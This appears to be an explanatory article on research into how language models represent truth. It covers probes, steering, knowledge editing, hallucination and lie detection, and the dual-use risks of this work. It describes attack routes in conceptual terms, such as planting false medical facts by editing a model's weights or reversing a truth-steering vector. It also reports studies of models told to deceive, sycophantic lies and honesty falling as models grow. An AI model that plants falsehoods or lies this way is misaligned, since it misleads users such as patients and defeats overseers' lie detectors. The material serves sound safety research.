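# Dual-use risks of research on how language models represent truth

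## Why could research on truth inside language models help and harm?

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside these models. Some researchers in this field look in a model's internal activity for signs of whether it treats a statement as true, and try to change what it then outputs. A method that finds where a model represents truth might expose false statements, but it might also help someone produce them.

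The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues in *Interpretability*, a research agenda, that many risks from future AI systems would shrink if people could ensure that the systems were honest. It therefore wants lie detectors that work on a model's internals. It also sees uses for editing a model's "beliefs" or steering its answers towards truth, though it judges that no such intervention has yet proved reliable. But methods for editing a model's stored knowledge can also "inject misinformation as readily as they can correct errors", as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. They do not conclude that anyone should restrict the research. Showing that research should stay unpublished because it could cause harm takes several further steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

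### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. In Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which researchers often study, each list has 8,192 entries. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module moves information between positions, so that the numbers at "contain" in "What do vaccines contain?" come to include information about vaccines. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Models seem to retrieve much of their factual knowledge in the MLPs.

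Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there, so the numbers after layer ℓ are a running total:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + all attention and MLP updates from layers 1 to ℓ

Here h(0) is the token's starting list. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the process again.

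The running totals and the other numbers the model computes along the way are its activations, which differ with every input. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer computes its update, and they stay the same from one question to the next. Because the updates add up, a researcher can look at the total partway through the layers or add something to it.

Looking at a model's activations does not change its output. Researchers collect activations for many statements they have labelled true or false, then train a probe, a small classifier, to tell the two groups apart. The simplest probe is a truth direction, which is a list of numbers d, one for each entry in the activations. True and false statements tend to separate along this direction. To score a new statement, researchers multiply d by the statement's activations h entry by entry and add up the results.

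Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, replacing h with h + αd. The size of α sets how hard to push, and its sign sets whether the push goes along d or against it. For example, if a model's activations had only two entries, with h = (3, 1) and d = (1, 0), the probe's score would be 3. Setting α = −5 would change the activations to (−2, 1) and the score to −2. A statement that scored as true would now score as false, and every later layer would compute with the altered numbers. The model's answer may not change, though, because later layers may make little use of that direction. Probing and steering both generally rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which is the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space or, in its weaker version, that only some concepts do.

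Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that the model states one stored fact differently from then on. ROME, a widely used editing method, alters a single matrix inside one MLP layer, according to *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). In-context editing, a milder method, puts the new "fact" into the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

In practice, steering must act on every new input, while a weight change happens once. But the two can overlap, as *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Adding a fixed vector to the output of an MLP is the same as adding it to the layer's bias, a constant stored alongside the model's weights. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues steered a model this way. Someone who redistributes a model file could therefore make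 a steering vector permanent.

All of this except in-context editing requires access to the model's internals. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that access. Ordinary users of a closed model can usually only send it text, so only the developer can probe, steer or edit its internals.

### One question, four ways to go wrong

Four terms in this field are easy to confuse because their meanings overlap. Suppose someone asks a model what vaccines contain. A good answer would mention the ingredient that prompts the immune response, stabilisers, and, in some vaccines, a small amount of an aluminium salt.

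Factuality is agreement between the model's statements and the world, regardless of what happened inside the model when it produced them. For example, "Some vaccines contain an aluminium salt" is factual, while "Vaccines contain tracking microchips" is not.

A model is honest when its statements match what it internally treats as true. If a user asks for a campaign leaflet and the model writes that vaccines contain microchips, while its activations represent that claim as false, the output is both false and dishonest. A model that says every vaccine contains mercury, because bad training data led it to treat that claim as true, would be honest but mistaken.

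Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, showed that factual accuracy and honesty do not always improve together. They asked models neutral questions to find out what each one believed, then asked about the same matter in a prompt that gave the model a reason to lie, and compared the answers. Across 27 models, factual accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean identical orderings), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A developer who reports better scores on factual questions has therefore not shown that the model is more honest. In this test, a model's "belief" is the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. Ren and colleagues infer belief from behaviour, whereas a probe infers it from activations, and the two methods may disagree.

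A hallucination is a fluent false or unsupported statement that nobody asked for. For example, a user asks about vaccines in good faith, and the model names an ingredient that no vaccine contains and cites a leaflet that does not exist. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, in which hallucinated text is nonsensical or departs from a source the model was given. It reserves "lie" for an untruth whose speaker knows the correct answer. A model that hallucinates may or may not know the correct answer. If its activations mark the invented ingredient as doubtful, a probe can detect that doubt. But if the model treats its invention as true, even a perfect probe will score it as true.

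A false claim in circulation is misinformation whether a person or a machine wrote it. The microchip story is one example, and it is disinformation when someone spreads it on purpose. The hallucinated ingredient becomes misinformation as soon as a user posts the answer online. Models can also pass on false claims from their training data without any attacker being involved. *Generative AI and health misinformation* (2026) describes models that repeat familiar vaccine scepticism and add causal explanations and scientific-sounding language, which make a false claim more plausible and easier to remember.

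A truth signal inside a model is most directly relevant to honesty. It is relevant to factuality only as far as the model's information is accurate, and to misinformation only when someone runs a circulating claim through a model that has accurate information about it.

### Dual use and marginal uplift

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines dual-use science as research and technology that has beneficial applications but could also be misused to cause harm. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) gives a narrower definition for language research: the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without harmful intent. Because this definition depends on intent, it excludes a chatbot that invents a vaccine ingredient, even though the error may hurt someone. It does cover a person who uses published editing code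 to plant the invented ingredient in a medical chatbot.

Kaffee and colleagues surveyed language researchers in 2022, and respondents rated interpretability's vulnerability to misuse at 3.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.8 for text generation. They named manipulation among the possible harms of interpretability. The score is a rough impression at best, because only 48 people completed the survey and it predates the release of ChatGPT.

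Almost any useful knowledge is dual-use to some degree, so the label does little to show how risky a piece of research is. A better measure is marginal uplift, which is what a published method lets an attacker do beyond what was already possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed a similar measure for open-weight models, the added risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models and older tools such as web search, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed it. Bengio and colleagues warn, however, that marginal measures can miss cumulative risk, because a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and still add up to a large increase.

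The vaccine example shows that the added risk from this research depends on what attackers can already do without it. An attacker who wants a thousand posts about microchips in vaccines would not need to find a truth direction first. *VaxGuard* (2025), a dataset of machine-written vaccine misinformation, documents that several language models already produce such text effectively, in the voice of a conspiracy theorist or an anti-vaccine activist. Another attacker might want a hospital's chatbot to give patients one false answer and behave normally otherwise. Asking a model to write propaganda would not achieve this, but altering the chatbot's weights might. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), researchers planted false biomedical facts in a model by changing 1.1% of its weights. They checked the result on a set of 1,025 facts, and the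 model's performance on other biomedical tasks held up. Research on truth inside models could help this second attacker considerably, provided that the attacker can get the altered model into the hospital.

Some findings improve understanding without helping attackers much. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a carefully built context can shift what a model internally treats as true, and presents this as a possible explanation of existing attacks rather than as a way to make stronger ones.

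### The argument in five premises

The case for treating this research as dangerous to publish rests on five premises:

1. Researchers can read a truth signal from a model's activations.
2. Reading that signal helps people detect false statements.
3. Researchers can also write to the signal, and doing so changes what the model asserts.
4. An attacker can reverse the writing, or aim it at chosen facts, to make a model assert falsehoods.
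5. Publishing the methods gives attackers more than it gives defenders.

The first two make up the protective case, and one can hold without the other. Ying and colleagues trained probes on several kinds of truth, from definitions to facts within fiction, and scored them by how often a probe ranks a true statement above a false one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on. But probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on examples of every kind did well on all of them, so the signal was present, but a monitor trained without the right examples would have missed those lies.

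Detecting truth in a model's activations also doesn't guarantee the ability to change its answers. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe finds a correlation between activations and labels. The model may not use the correlated direction when it composes an answer. When Ying and colleagues steered along directions specific to one kind of truth, the odds of a correct answer against an incorrect one rose by only about 5% on average. Steering along the direction common to all kinds lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, which counts equally against the hope of making models truthful and the fear of making them lie.

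The premise about attackers combines two different threats, reversing a steering vector and changing a chosen fact. Reversing the vector takes only a minus sign, but the effects may not be symmetrical, and a push that slightly improves answers in one direction may ruin the model's fluency in the other. Attackers can change a chosen fact through knowledge editing, which does not need a truth direction. ROME, for example, looks for the weights that store a particular association and rewrites them. Youssef and colleagues cite a 99.8% success rate for it on GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019. This threat would remain even if every truth probe turned out to be worthless, so it is a mistake to attribute the whole risk of planted falsehoods to research on truth signals.

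The fifth premise does not follow from the first four, which concern what the methods can do. The fifth compares how much attackers and defenders each gain over what they could do before. Suppose the first four premises hold, but attackers already had easier ways to corrupt a model and few developers had any means of monitoring one. Publication would then help defenders more. With the same technical facts, it would help attackers more if they had lacked only the method and defenders had no way to find an altered model once it was in use.

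Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that whether publication helps attackers more than defenders depends on whether attackers would obtain the knowledge anyway and have the skill to apply it. It also depends on whether a defence exists and how easily it spreads. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, because programmers can write a patch in weeks and automatic updates deliver it. Misuse of AI more often exploits social habits that can't be changed quickly, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore argued, tentatively, that publishing AI research would be net negative for security in a significant fraction of cases, though they deliberately excluded the wider benefits of open science. Barez and colleagues emphasise some of those benefits, especially independent scrutiny and replication,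 and favour openness, with caution about detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour. Neither work measures how much truth probes, steering or editing have helped attackers or defenders.

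## How do researchers find a truth signal, and what does it track?

The argument's first premise is that researchers can read a truth signal from a model's activations. Building a probe that separates true statements from false ones is fairly easy, but working out what the probe detects is harder, and researchers still disagree about it.

### Building a probe

Researchers start with statements whose truth is easy to check. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark compiled a widely used collection for *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), including simple sentences saying which country a city is in. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) used 1,594 of these city sentences, half true and half false, with 1,116 for training a probe and 478 for testing it.

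They ran each sentence through Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and recorded the activations at the last token, in this case the full stop. Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so only the last position can draw on the whole sentence. At each layer, this gave a list of 4,096 numbers for every sentence. They then trained a classifier to predict the label, true or false, from the list.

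The usual classifier is logistic regression. If h is the list of activations for one statement and μ is the average list over the training set, the probe computes:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

As before, the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding the results, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the numbers in w until p(true) is close to 1 for statements labelled true and close to 0 for the rest. The trained w is the truth direction at that layer.

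Marks and Tegmark used a simpler probe, which takes the average activations of the true statements, μ_T, and subtracts the average of the false ones, μ_F:

d = μ_T − μ_F

score = d · (h − m), where m = (μ_T + μ_F) / 2

The point m is halfway between the two averages. A statement is on the true side if its score is positive and on the false side if its score is negative.

Suppose activations had only two entries, averaging (2, 1) for true statements and (0, 1) for false ones. The direction is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (1, 1). A new claim at (1.6, 0.7) differs from the midpoint by (0.6, −0.3), so its score is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × (−0.3) = 1.2, and the probe labels it true. The second entry has no effect because its average is the same for true and false statements. Putting 1.2 through σ would give 0.77, but that would not mean the claim has a 77% chance of being true, because the number depends on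 how far apart the averages are and nobody has checked it against how often such claims are true.

A probe trained only on statements about cities might have learned something specific to cities rather than truth, so researchers also test it on other topics, such as chemical elements or inventors. They usually report the AUROC, the ranking score from the previous section, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score near 0 means the probe separates true statements from false ones very well but ranks the false ones higher.

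In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues tested whether a classifier with thousands of numbers to work with would find a separation in almost anything. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on the result. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, whereas all four probes reached 1.0 with the real weights. The separation therefore comes from the model's training, but this control can't show whether the probes detect truth or something that usually accompanies it.

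### Finding a direction without labels

Training a probe on labels limits it to questions that people can already answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Collin Burns and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The researcher writes each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and collects activations for both versions. Subtracting the average of each group removes most of the difference that comes from the words "yes" and "no" themselves. A probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises this quantity over all pairs:

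loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.1, its loss is 0.01. If it gives 0.5 for both versions, the loss is 0.25, and if it gives 0.9 for both, the loss is 1.45.

This method has two weaknesses. A probe can have the same loss as its mirror image, which calls every true answer false, so the researcher still needs some way to tell which end of the direction means "true". Other properties also flip between the two versions of a question, such as what a particular character in a story would say, and nothing in the formula favors truth over them.

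### Why would training produce a truth direction?

Language models first learn by predicting the next token, without being asked to sort statements into true and false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that truth helps with prediction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can better predict what follows, which lowers its loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces.

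They looked for this clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the event mentions were certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was about twice that, at 0.09%. This is weak support, because the labels record how an article presents an event. If an article accurately reported that a rumoured strike never took place, the strike would still be labelled false.

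To see whether clustering alone could produce a truth direction, Ravfogel and colleagues built a toy world. Each training example had four tokens, namely a subject, its attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes were correct. Otherwise, both were drawn at random. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores the first pair must hedge when it predicts the last token. If it checks the first pair, it can tell whether to rely on its memory. When there are very many possible attributes, the check lowers the loss by the binary entropy of ρ:

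H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is a full bit when half the examples are false, and only about 0.08 bits when 1% are.

The trained network checked the first pair by a kind of subtraction. After "capital of France", it added "Paris" from memory and subtracted the attribute given in the text. If that attribute was "Paris", the two largely cancelled, but if it was "Rome", both remained and increased the geometric length of the list of activations. Transformers then normalise, or rescale each list to a standard length. After a false pair, this shrank everything else in the list, so the next prediction became less confident. The rescaling also allowed a linear probe to separate true cases from false ones, whereas before it a probe did no better than always guessing the more common label.

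Training went through two phases. A one-layer model trained on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with 99% true examples, first memorised which attribute belonged to each subject in fewer than 1,000 batches. At that point it predicted the memorised attribute with near certainty, even after a false first pair. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and around the same time the model became less confident in the memorised attribute after a false pair. When 99.9% of the examples were true, the direction still appeared, but later. Small transformers trained on English sentences about real facts went through the same two phases.

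Ravfogel and colleagues then tested a real model, Llama-3-8B, on sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower when the claim followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. This fits the hypothesis, but a model that doesn't track truth could produce the same result, because language models are good at continuing patterns and a third wrong answer continues the pattern set by the first two. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possible route to a truth direction, and do not expect large models to work in exactly this way.

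In their toy world, the "true" attribute is the one that most often accompanies a subject in the training data. In a real model, too, the statements on the true side are best understood as the ones that the training text supports. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* contains a similar warning that probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs. The distinction doesn't matter for a fact like the capital of France, but a probe that works as designed could still label a myth as true if people repeat the myth more often than they correct it.

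Another problem is that the labels reflect what the researchers know rather than what the model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example of a sentence placing the city of Bissau in Congo. Anyone with a map can label it false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for either answer. Training a probe to classify the sentence as false would then fit the probe to the researcher's knowledge rather than the model's.

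Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third category, "neither", for statements about invented things, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion weights on statements about cities, medicines and word definitions. Standard probes often confidently classified the statements about invented things as true or false, even when allowed to abstain. A probe that examined every token and learned separate directions for true, false and neither was more successful. Its true and false directions were not opposites, as they would be if true and false were two ends of a single line. A low score on an ordinary truth probe can therefore mean that the training text contradicts a claim, or that it contains nothing on the subject. The difference matters for hallucinations, which often involve things that do not exist.

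### How far does one direction reach?

Early truth probes had trouble with negation. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that a probe trained on plain statements failed on statements with an added "not". In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues repeated this test on eight Llama models and six topics. Their probes passed on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers concluded that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction, so a better probe would not help. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a pass, so a passing probe could still make many mistakes.

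The choice of layer also matters. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain city statements was almost perfect from layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B. But between layers 4 and 10, the same kind of probe scored close to 0 on negated statements, ranking nearly all the false ones above the true ones. It seemed to track whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". The problem disappeared by the middle layers. A researcher who tested only plain statements at an early layer would not have seen that the probe was tracking something other than truth.

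Probes failed on harder claims at every layer. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements that require counting, such as "exactly two of these five cities are in Germany". A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, though one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The truth directions worked well for facts that a model can recall, but poorly for claims that it has to work out in several steps. Poulis and colleagues tested models with up to 9 billion weights, so larger ones may do better.

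Transfer to question answering looks more encouraging. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained a probe only on simple statements, then used it to filter 20 sampled answers to each of a set of trivia questions. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with 55% of all the answers. That is an improvement for a probe trained without any questions, but more than a third of the accepted answers were still wrong.

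All these tests used cleanly written sentences. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to true-or-false statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models. On the original statements, probes of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. In every model family and dataset they tried, probe performance fell steadily as the model assigned lower probability to the wording.

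Haller and colleagues also trained new probes on the altered sentences and found that true and false statements had become harder to separate in the activations themselves, so these failures can't all come from using an old probe on unfamiliar text. This is a problem for screening social media posts, where typos and odd phrasing are common. Asking the model directly whether a statement was true didn't help, since that method deteriorated even faster than the probes.

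The truth direction also depends on the rest of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put a short question before each statement, asking whether it was correct, the truth direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. The question also helped probes trained on arithmetic with two operations transfer to simple facts. These probes had transferred only weakly before, but now reached an average AUROC of 0.96.

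In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how adding a background passage to a prompt changes a model's truth signal. For each claim, they subtracted the activations for a false completion from those for a true one, once with the passage and once without, and calculated the angle between the two differences. In four models, the angle was close to 90 degrees in the early layers and fell sharply towards the middle ones, but it never reached zero. It was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. A probe fitted to statements without context may therefore point in a different direction from the truth signal in a system that gives the model documents to read.

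But false material in the prompt does not always disturb a probe. Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B five worked examples before each exam question, three of them wrong. Their probe judged the final answer almost as well as when all five were right. In the experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, however, false sentences sharply lowered the probability of a correct answer. This contrast would be expected if a prompt can change a model's answer more easily than its truth signal. It is only suggestive, because the two teams used different models and tasks.

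Telling a model to lie tests this idea more directly. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements honestly, gave them a neutral instruction, or told them to answer incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B judged about 97% of plain statements correctly with the neutral instruction, but only about 10% when told to deceive. Some models complied much less. A version of Mistral-7B told to deceive still answered correctly 92% of the time.

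Long and colleagues could predict the model's answer from its activations under all three instructions. The instruction to deceive changed the activations most in the early and middle layers, while the honest and neutral versions stayed close together. They suggest that the model keeps the factual signal and that later layers reverse the answer. That may be right, but their probes learned to predict the answer the model was about to give, not the truth. When a model lies nine times out of ten, its answer is usually the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts one will also predict the other. The result shows that the information is still there, but not whether the probe picked up the fact or the planned reply.

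Ying and colleagues separated truth from deception in a different way, by prompting Llama-3.3-70B to play a dishonest person. A true statement then went against what the user had asked for, so it counted as the lie. A probe that tracked factual truth should have scored close to 0 on this test, because all the labels were reversed, while one that tracked what the user expected should have scored close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, which fits neither prediction.

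Even so, the researchers propose that models have a spectrum of truth directions, including some that work for every kind of truth and others that work for only one. To find the general ones, they trained a probe on all their data, removed its direction from the activations and trained another on what was left. The first five directions they found this way were all accurate across every kind of statement. After removing the general directions, they trained probes on one kind of statement at a time. These probes were still accurate on their own kind but dropped towards chance on the others.

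The spectrum helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed. A probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of general and narrow directions, and how well it transfers depends on the mixture. Ying and colleagues could predict the transfer almost perfectly from the angle between two probes, once they had measured that angle properly. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposites. They weighted it by Σ, the covariance of the test activations, which records how much the activations vary along each direction:

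similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

The activations had 8,192 entries, but most of the variation lay along fewer than 100 directions. Ordinary cosine similarity weights all directions equally, so it picks up a lot of noise. It explained 56% of the variation in transfer, while the weighted version explained 98%.

This casts doubt on arguments that models have several unrelated notions of truth because their probes are nearly perpendicular. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Correctness Is a Direction* from ordinary cosine similarities, most of which were below 0.17. But in the small Qwen model they tested, a direction fitted to science questions improved accuracy on biology questions by about 20 percentage points, even though the science and biology directions were almost perpendicular. The same direction lowered accuracy at completing everyday sentences by 11 points.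 These transfer results support a signal that is only partly shared.

Training a model to be a helpful assistant seems to reduce the shared part of the truth signal. Ying and colleagues compared Llama models before and after this training, using probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional statements. In the 70-billion-weight model, the AUROC on sycophantic lies was 0.74 before and 0.62 after. In the 8-billion-weight model, it fell to 0.59. Ready-made probes are therefore worse at detecting this kind of lie in the chat versions that people use.

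### Do activations hold more than the answer?

A probe is useful only if it reveals more than the model's answer and stated confidence do, and several researchers have argued that it does. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on activations at the exact tokens of an answer, such as a name or a date, and detected errors better than existing methods. Their classifier transferred between tasks that need similar skills, but they doubt that a universal truth signal exists.

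Armstrong and colleagues reported much larger gains. They used fifty questions to find the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers, then chose the multiple-choice answer whose activations lay furthest in that direction. One Qwen model scored 48% on science questions when they chose the answer it gave the highest probability, and 80% with the new method. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 29% to 80%.

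The comparison may unfairly favour the activations, because the direction was fitted using fifty labelled examples and the probabilities were used without any. A direction fitted to TruthfulQA can also pick up on how the correct answers in that test are worded. The probability of an answer's exact text, meanwhile, may be a poor guide to which answer the model would choose if asked. When Armstrong and colleagues let a model write its own answers to trivia questions, using their direction to pick the best one gave 35.3% accuracy, slightly worse than the 36.0% from taking the model's first choice.

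Three studies from autumn 2026 used stronger baselines and found much less of a signal. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that in ordinary text generation, ten simple features of the visible answer did as well as probes or better. It also found that rough automatic rules for marking answers correct can create a false probe signal that survives the usual transfer tests.

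*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (October 2026) measured how much activations improve an error detector that already has output-side information. On multiple-choice questions, they raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task that depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, partly because the baseline was already close to perfect. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero, but only the largest was clearly above 0.02. The activations held information that the output lacked, but it improved detection only slightly in most of these tests.

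*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used the prompt as a baseline for predicting whether a small model would answer correctly. Prompt features such as the question's category already predicted this fairly well. Activations improved accuracy by about 3 percentage points at most, which was within the noise, and lowered it for one group of questions. Activations must contain information about whether a model will refuse or make something up, because that is the model's own decision. But whether an answer is correct depends partly on the world, and nothing guarantees that the model represents its correctness.

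There is still some evidence that models form verdicts their output doesn't show. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* tested a model on descriptions of an ant walking across a grid, asking whether the ant ended up at a given position. The wrong positions were correct answers to other items, so the wording of an answer gave no clue to whether it was right. On long paths, which the model could not follow, the AUROC was 0.54 for the output and 0.58 for the probe. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, it was 0.59 for the output and 0.70 for the probe.

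## Can the signal detect hallucinations, lies and misinformation?

The argument's second premise is that reading the truth signal helps people detect false statements. People want detectors for three jobs: catching details that a model has made up, catching a model that contradicts what it treats as true, and checking claims that somebody else wrote. A probe that does one of these jobs well may be useless for another.

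### Invented names and dates

Early hallucination detectors mostly judged short trivia answers, each with a single fact to check. Long answers are harder to judge because true and invented details can appear in the same sentence. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented details while the model is still writing. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations, which have clear beginnings and ends.

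To get labelled examples, they prompted five models for detailed answers on subjects such as court cases and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers, and any it could not confirm counted as hallucinated. These labels contain mistakes. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered entities.

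The basic probe is a logistic regression that scores every token, and an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. The researchers chose the maximum because an error may occupy only part of an entity, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". A second version also trains adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. The adapters improve detection but can change what the model writes.

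The main baseline was semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty from repeated answers. The researcher asks the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If ten answers all name the same city, H is 0. If five name one city and five name another, H is 1 bit, which suggests the model is guessing. This method requires generating many extra answers, and it misses any mistake the model makes every time.

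On long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.87 for the basic probe and 0.90 for the version with adapters. The gap was wider on medical answers, which were not in the probes' training data (0.60 against 0.87 and 0.91). The probes even detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems fairly well (0.86 and 0.88). Their lead was smaller on short answers, and on trivia with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a simple measure of next-token uncertainty slightly outperformed the basic probe.

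A detector with a high AUROC can still make too many mistakes to be useful. When Obeso and colleagues set the threshold so that their best probe wrongly flagged 10% of genuine entities, it caught 72% of the hallucinated ones in long factual answers. They also tried stopping the model whenever the probe's score for a token was too high. On a hard trivia test, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it early made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The probes can also miss errors that involve only real entities, such as crediting one real scientist with another's discovery.

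It is unclear how much of this performance depends on the activations of the model that wrote the answer. Probes trained on one model detected hallucinations in other models' answers almost as well, usually within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. Obeso and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes capture general features of factuality. But a model reading another model's answer has no access to that model's uncertainty, so much of the signal must come from the text and the reading model's own knowledge. Unlike the probes, none of the baselines were trained on the labelled answers. A text classifier with the same training might have come much closer to the probes' performance, since *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found that a few features of the visible text could match probes.

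Later studies have tried to locate hallucinations within a text. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to decide whether neighbouring tokens belong to the same entity and another to judge whether that entity is hallucinated. Its system also uses probes to provide a training reward. Judging single tokens is difficult. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites work by Snel and Oh, who used the model's uncertainty to detect the first token of a hallucinated passage with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but did little better than chance on the tokens after it.

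A probe can also read the activations before the model writes anything. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), a probe separated questions that a model could answer from questions that it got wrong in all eight attempts. The AUROC was 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B. The question's length and its subject's popularity were much weaker predictors, with AUROCs of 0.60 or lower. The test left out questions that the model sometimes gets right, which are probably the hardest to classify. A warning before the answer could prompt the model to search or decline, but it can't show which detail in a long answer is wrong.

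### Statements the model treats as false

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect lies, using activations from pairs of prompts, one calling for honesty and the other for deception. They reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens. The original paper described using an average score for each answer. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing test.

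Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute later tested this kind of probe on 31 open-weight models. They told each model to lie about trivia it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, where 0.5 is chance. The Goldowsky-Dill method had a median score of 0.84. A new probe, which reads the activations while the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?", had a median of 0.82. Detection tended to be better on more capable models.

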